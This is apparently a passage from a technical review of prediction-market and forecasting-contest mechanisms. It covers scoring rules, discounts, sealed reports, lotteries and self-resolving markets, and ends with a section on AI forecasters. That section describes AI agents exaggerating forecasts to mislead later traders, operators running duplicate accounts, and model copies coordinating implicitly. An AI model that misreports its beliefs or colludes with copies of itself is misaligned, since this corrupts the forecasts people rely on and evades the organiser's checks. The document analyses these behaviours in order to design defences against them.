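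In the launch example, reporting 95% lowers Alice's payment by 0.0225 on her first turn and raises it by 0.0355 on her second. The lie stops benefiting her once the weight on her first report is about 1.58 times the weight on Bob's. A ratio of about 1.94 removes the benefit of reporting 99%, and a ratio of about 2.06 removes the benefit of every false report she could make. Ban states the condition in terms of the times of Alice's two reports, but under the payment formula the second weight is the one on Bob's report, since that is the report she replaces.

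An organiser who doesn't know what Alice believes needs a steeper discount. If she believes 95%, the ratio has to be about 2.83, and it rises to 3.25 as her belief approaches certainty. It also depends on how good Bob's evidence is. If his signal is right a share *a* of the time, a ratio of

*a*²/(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)²/*a*

keeps Alice honest whatever she believes. This is 3.25 when Bob is right 80% of the time and 8.11 when he is right 90% of the time.

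If several forecasters with independent 80% signals report between Alice's turns, each one multiplies the required ratio by 3.25. Giving each report 31% of the weight of the one before it would therefore keep her honest however many forecasters reported between her turns. But the fifth report would then have less than 1% of the first report's weight, so later forecasters would have little reason to look for new evidence.

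Chen and colleagues had earlier proposed a different discount for the LMSR, which applies a single weight *w* to the whole trade, so a forecaster earns *w* times the difference between the new score and the old one. Honesty remains the only equilibrium when evidence is conditionally independent. Forecasters may still bluff when it is unconditionally independent, but the price converges exponentially fast to the forecast that uses everyone's information.

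That guarantee can be weak. In the example where one type of connector is used 60% of the time, suppose payments halve after each pair of trades. The proof then guarantees at best that the expected gap between the price and the full-information forecast, measured as relative entropy, shrinks by about 5% every 17 trades. The price may converge faster in practice.

Ban argues that this version reduces bluffing but doesn't prevent it, and that Ban's own version can restore honesty unless the forecasters' signals are perfectly correlated given the outcome. The two versions differ less in the three-move game, where Alice also stops reporting 95% under the earlier rule if the weight on her first turn is at least 1.58 times the weight on her second. Chen and colleagues mainly show what even a mild discount achieves in the long run, while Ban mainly shows how steep a discount must be to make forecasters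 honest from the start.

### Where discounting fails

The required discount grows without limit as signals approach perfect negative correlation. For two equally accurate signals with normally distributed errors, a log score and no prior information, Ban's formula reduces to a ratio of 1/(2(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation. The ratio is 5 at a correlation of −0.9 and 50 at −0.99.

The connectors are a yes-or-no example of perfect correlation, because the outcome and Alice's connector together determine Bob's. If Alice reports as if she had the other type, Bob becomes certain of the wrong answer. Under the log rule, she can then gain an unlimited amount by correcting him, so no finite discount removes the incentive to lie. Under the Brier rule, she gains at most 1 from the correction and the lie lowers her score by 0.04, so a discount ratio of 25 is enough.

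Ban's discount also has the flaw of paying for repeated reports, which matters more when bots can report for free. Both standard scores are zero or negative, so replacing a report with an identical one at a lower weight earns money. Ban calls the effect minor, since the organiser's total loss stays bounded. But Ban also suggests lowering the weight with each report instead of over time, so that the discount is steepest when trading is busy. Suppose the Brier market opens at 50% and the weight halves with every report. A bot with no information could repeat 50% ten times and collect almost all of the organiser's 0.25 budget, whatever happened to the launch. Chen and colleagues' version pays nothing for repeats.

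Discounting also doesn't fully help when Bob unknowingly counts an article twice because Alice has read it too. Alice's honest belief in that case is 80%. Under a discounted log rule, her best first report is about 88% if her weight is twice Bob's and about 81% if it is ten times his, so the discount reduces the exaggeration but never fully removes it.

Ban concedes that organisers usually have only a rough idea of how the evidence is structured, and calls the practical advice speculative. The advice is that organisers should discount heavily after sudden news, when everyone rushes to update, and reset the weights at unannounced times during quiet periods, so that forecasters can't plan a lie around a reset.

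### Choosing the scoring rule

Switching from the Brier rule to the log rule removes the launch lie without any discount. This is probably the easiest remedy to adopt, because the LMSR is already a standard design and still caps the organiser's loss. It keeps reports honest when signals are conditionally independent and the forecasters know this.

But it can't make Alice honest if she has a large enough stake in the price. Huang and Shoham describe a proposal by Craig Boutilier to offset such a stake with a payment. For example, if a vaccine maker gained £1 for every point the flu forecast rose, the organiser could charge it £1 per point. The organiser would have to know the size of the stake, and no feasible payment would deter a manipulator who doesn't care about money.

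### Sealed reports

If nobody sees Alice's forecast until everyone has submitted theirs, she can't use it to mislead Bob. Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting is then her best strategy however their evidence is related, as long as she has no stake in how readers react afterwards.

Sealing the reports also stops Bob from building on what Alice knows, so the organiser has to combine their forecasts. Suppose each has an independent signal that puts the launch at 80%. Averaging their forecasts gives 80%, but the right answer is 94%, which the organiser could get by multiplying the odds. If both had read the same article, though, 80% would have been right. The organiser, rather than Bob, therefore has to judge how much their evidence overlaps, but can at least study how similar the forecasters' past errors were.

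AI forecasters may lose little if their forecasts are hidden from one another, since Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups gained little from reading each other's forecasts. Li and colleagues' system is a compromise that hides only the probabilities, so agents still see one another's arguments. An agent could still exaggerate in its arguments, but others can check the sources it cites more easily than they can check a bare number.

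Metaculus' FutureEval tournament is a working example of sealing, but not a test of whether it makes bots more honest.

### Limits on each trade

Huang and Shoham designed trade limits to stop a manipulator who wants a high price and doesn't mind losing money. They consider the worst case, in which honest traders don't suspect manipulation. Each trader may move the price by at most a fixed amount per turn, and a trader who moves it by less than the limit has revealed their belief. The market stops once all but one of the traders have revealed their beliefs.

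For example, suppose the market opens at 50% with a limit of 10 points. The manipulator pushes the price to 60%. An honest trader who now believes the probability is 57% moves the price down 3 points, which reveals that belief. Only the manipulator still wants to move the price, so the market stops at 57%.

The method relies on the manipulator pretending to have the strongest possible evidence, which takes the most turns to express. Huang and Shoham simulated markets with two to four traders, each with 100 possible signals. With two traders and a small enough limit, the manipulator was usually the last to finish more than 80% of the time. At best, stopping early cut the distortion to about a tenth of what it would have been had trading continued. Limits helped less when honest traders were also likely to have very favourable evidence, and too small a limit sometimes reduced accuracy.

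These simulations used programmed traders, not language models, and the honest ones considered only their current trade. A manipulator that knew the stopping rule could pretend to have slightly weaker evidence and finish early, so that the market stopped with its false evidence included. A manipulator with two accounts could finish with the first and keep pushing the price with the second. Small distortions could also get through, since Rasooly and Rozzi's 5-point pushes on Manifold would have fitted within many of the limits that Huang and Shoham tested.

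### Contests with an honest winner

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, propose a lottery to remove the reward for extreme forecasts in single-prize contests. They prove that no contest can make honesty strictly better than every alternative unless it picks its winner partly at random.

With *n* entrants, and scores between 0 and 1 such as 1 minus the Brier penalty, their lottery gives each entrant a chance of winning equal to

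(1/*n*) × (1 + own score − average score of the others).

If reports are sealed, an entrant can't change the others' scores, so it has the best chance of winning when it maximises its own expected score. Suppose Alice believes the launch has an 80% chance of being on time, and Bob reports 50%. She wins 54.5% of the time if she reports 80%, and 52.5% of the time if she reports 100%.

Rewarding honesty makes the contest much less decisive. Alice would win 80% of the time in an ordinary contest against the same report from Bob. For one question and two entrants, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no honest contest can pick the more accurate forecaster more reliably than their lottery does. Under similar conditions, they also rule out honest contests that rank entrants by the log score, because that score has no lower limit. An organiser therefore can't simply use the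 log rule in an honest contest to get the protection it gives in a market.

The lottery rewards honesty only if reports are sealed, so that no forecaster sees another's report before submitting their own. Suppose Bob sees Alice's report, trusts it and combines it with his own 80% signal before reporting. Alice's chance of winning is 47.9% if she reports 80% and 48.5% if she reports 95%. She gains by misleading him, even though she never reports again, because the lottery compares her score with his.

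When there are many questions, the organiser can hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. Entrants still do best by reporting honestly if they think the questions are unrelated, and the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as questions are added. If the questions are related, the organiser can draw one question at random and hold only that lottery. Honest reporting is then the best strategy however the questions are related, but no entrant's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*. Witkowski and colleagues show that no contest can reliably find the best forecaster if every question has the same answer, since each new question then adds no information.

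The number of questions the lottery needs is a serious obstacle. With 100 entrants, a perfect forecaster facing 99 rivals who are always certain and wrong wins each question's lottery only 2% of the time, while each rival wins just under 1%. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proves that the number of questions needed grows roughly as *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of entrants.

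Frongillo and colleagues propose a weighted draw that needs far fewer questions when there are many entrants. Each entrant's chance of winning is proportional to exp(η × total score), where η is a small number that the organiser chooses. Because η is small, one question barely changes anyone's chance, which keeps entrants nearly honest for the same reason as in Monroe and colleagues' result about two uncertain forecasters. Frongillo and colleagues prove that any report more than 4η from an entrant's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do.

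The table gives the number of questions that their proofs show to be enough for at least a 95% chance of picking a winner whose average squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is within 0.1 of the best entrant's.

| Entrants | One lottery per question | Weighted draw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 444,000 | 166,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 million | 212,000 |

At these settings the weighted draw keeps reports within one percentage point of beliefs. Fewer questions may be enough in practice, but the tolerance is already loose. In Spiro's comparison, the Metaculus crowd and the best model differed by only 0.077 in Brier score. The 2017 Kaggle basketball contest that Frongillo and colleagues use for comparison had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 questions.

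Their analysis also assumes beliefs are fixed, so it doesn't cover Bob changing his mind after reading Alice's report. It does extend to contests where entrants see each outcome before forecasting the next event. According to *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023), the guarantees still hold in these contests even if events are related, as long as the organiser judges accuracy given what has already happened.

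Monroe and colleagues observe that organisers rarely use either proposal. A prize that often goes to someone other than the top scorer may be hard to explain to entrants.

### Markets without a checkable answer

Some questions, such as how many jobs a policy created, never get a clear answer. For such questions, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays forecasters according to a later forecast instead of an outcome.

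1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and report once.
2. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability.
3. The last forecast stands in for the truth. If it is *r*, a forecaster who moved the price from *q*′ to *q* earns *r* ln(*q*/*q*′) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*′)).
4. The last few forecasters, including the one whose report sets *r*, receive a flat fee.

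This design uses the LMSR's payment rule but scores reports against the last forecaster's forecast instead of the outcome. It works because the last forecaster has seen everyone's reports and so knows more than anyone before. If Alice honestly reports 80%, she expects Bob to end up at 94% with probability 0.68 and at 50% with probability 0.32. These average 80%, so her own belief is her best guess of Bob's final forecast.

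But Alice can also influence the last forecast. She earns more when that forecast is close to certain and agrees with her, so she has a reason to push it towards certainty. The remedy is to have enough new evidence arrive between her report and the last one. The table shows her expected payment if later forecasters believe her and each has an independent signal that is right 80% of the time.

| Independent signals after Alice's report | She reports 80% | She reports 95% |
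|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.452 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.205 |
| 10 | 0.193 | 0.097 |

With ten signals, the evidence outweighs her exaggeration and she is left with a bad forecast. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because too little new evidence follows their reports, so scoring them against the final forecast would reward them for distorting it. The market closes at random, so nobody knows in advance whether they will be among the last few. If the organiser wants about 20 scored forecasters and 10 on flat fees, they should close the market with probability 1/30 after each report. Each forecaster then has a 29% chance of receiving only the fee.

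Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if signals are conditionally independent, everyone starts from the same prior and each signal carries some minimum amount of information. In other equilibria, everyone gives the same report regardless of evidence, which earns them nothing, or everyone swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no".

Copies of one model would undermine the key assumption, because if the later forecasters have all read the same article and learned to interpret it the same way, ten reports may contain little more than one signal. Begin and colleagues' ten copies of Llama were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. On that rough comparison, Alice is near the top of the table, where exaggeration more than doubles her pay. The organiser should therefore count independent sources of evidence when choosing how many forecasters to put on flat fees.

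If earlier reports have misled the later forecasters, the market can penalize a forecaster for being right. Suppose the price is 95%, and a forecaster with good evidence moves it to 80%. If later forecasters ignore that evidence and return the price to 95%, the honest forecaster loses 0.094. An ordinary market eventually scores forecasts against the outcome, which rewards better forecasts on average, but nothing outside this market corrects the mistake.

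Srinivasan and colleagues mention that an organiser with enough trusted forecasters could have them forecast last. An organiser could also run two separate markets and score the forecasters in each against forecasts from the other, so that Alice can't influence the forecast that determines her score. Forecasters then have some incentive to stay close to the prior, though this also fades if the other market has enough independent evidence. Each market's price uses only half the information, and if the same model filled both markets, they would still share its errors. Srinivasan and colleagues call testing their design the most important next step.

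### What AI forecasters change

Creating another AI forecaster can be as easy as opening another account. Suppose ten equally good entrants each have a 10% chance of winning Witkowski and colleagues' single-question lottery. If one operator enters nine more copies of its system, its chance rises to 10/19, or about 53%. Duplicates could also earn their operator extra payments under group scoring and extra flat fees in a self-resolving market.

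An ordinary market scoring rule is less vulnerable to duplicate accounts. Three accounts that move the price from 50% to 60%, then 70%, then 80% earn the same total as one account that moves it straight from 50% to 80%. Duplicates help only by evading a limit on how often someone may trade or how far they may move the price.

To detect duplicates, the organiser needs to check more than names. If one operator keeps the profits of several accounts, or trains their models on a pooled reward, the organiser should treat those accounts as one player. The Alice-Bob-Alice analysis then applies, with the operator's accounts as Alice and everyone who reports between them as Bob. A rule of one report per account doesn't stop the operator from reporting again through another account.

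Copies that share weights but have separate rewards are a less clear case. One copy doesn't profit from another's correction, so it has no ordinary financial reason to create the need for one. But copies can predict each other well and might coordinate without exchanging messages, particularly if earlier training rewarded them as a group. Also, an organiser may not know that two companies' products run on the same model.

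AI operators have an advantage over the organisers of human markets because they can set the training reward directly. In a system where several models forecast and another combines their answers, the operator can apply a proper scoring rule to each member's forecast before any other member sees it, and give no reward for influencing the others. The operator can also use a fresh copy of the model for each report, with no memory of earlier rounds and no share in later rewards, which rules out planned re-entry.

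Group scoring also becomes more attractive in this setting. Its main drawbacks are that it pays free riders and puts no limit on total payments, but neither matters much when rewards are numbers in a training run and the operator decides who takes part. However, the models may learn slowly, because one that contributed nothing gets the same reward as one that found the crucial fact.

None of this binds an operator that trains an agent to make money in someone else's market. That operator benefits if its agent learns to mislead others, so the market's organiser still needs payment rules, sealing and identity checks.

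The papers that propose these remedies did not test them on AI systems. Galanis and Begin and colleagues ran LMSR markets with AI agents, but didn't compare scoring rules or try discounts. The experiment outlined in the previous section could do both. Under the Brier rule, the theory predicts that a model with a belief of 80% will stop exaggerating strategically once the ratio of weights passes about 2.06. A miscalibrated model would keep overstating its forecast past that point.

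### How the designs compare

| Design | Honest? | Full disclosure? | Prompt? | Cost to organiser | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSR without a discount | If signals are conditionally independent | By each trader's last turn | Under the same condition | Capped | Proofs; AI agents have traded in it |
| Group scoring | Yes, but some lies cost nothing | Yes | No | Grows with participants | Proof |
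| Lowest score counts | Yes, with verified identities | Not of news that arrives after the report | No | Capped | Proof |
| Ban's discounting | If steep enough and signals aren't perfectly correlated | Yes | Yes | Capped | Proof |
| Chen and colleagues' discounting | Bluffing may remain | In the long run | Not always | Capped | Proof |
| Sealed reports with proper scores | Yes, without an outside stake | Of each forecast, but not the evidence behind it | By the deadline | Grows with participants | Proof; Metaculus uses sealing with bots |
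| Trade limits | Reduce the effect of one manipulator | Of all but one trader's belief | Slower | Capped | Simulations with programmed traders |
| Lottery contest | Yes, if sealed | Of each forecast | By the deadline | One prize | Proof |
| Weighted-draw contest | Nearly, if sealed and questions are unrelated | Nearly | By the deadline | One prize | Proof |
| Self-resolving market | In one equilibrium, with enough independent later evidence | Yes, in that equilibrium | Yes, on arrival | Capped, plus flat fees | Proof |
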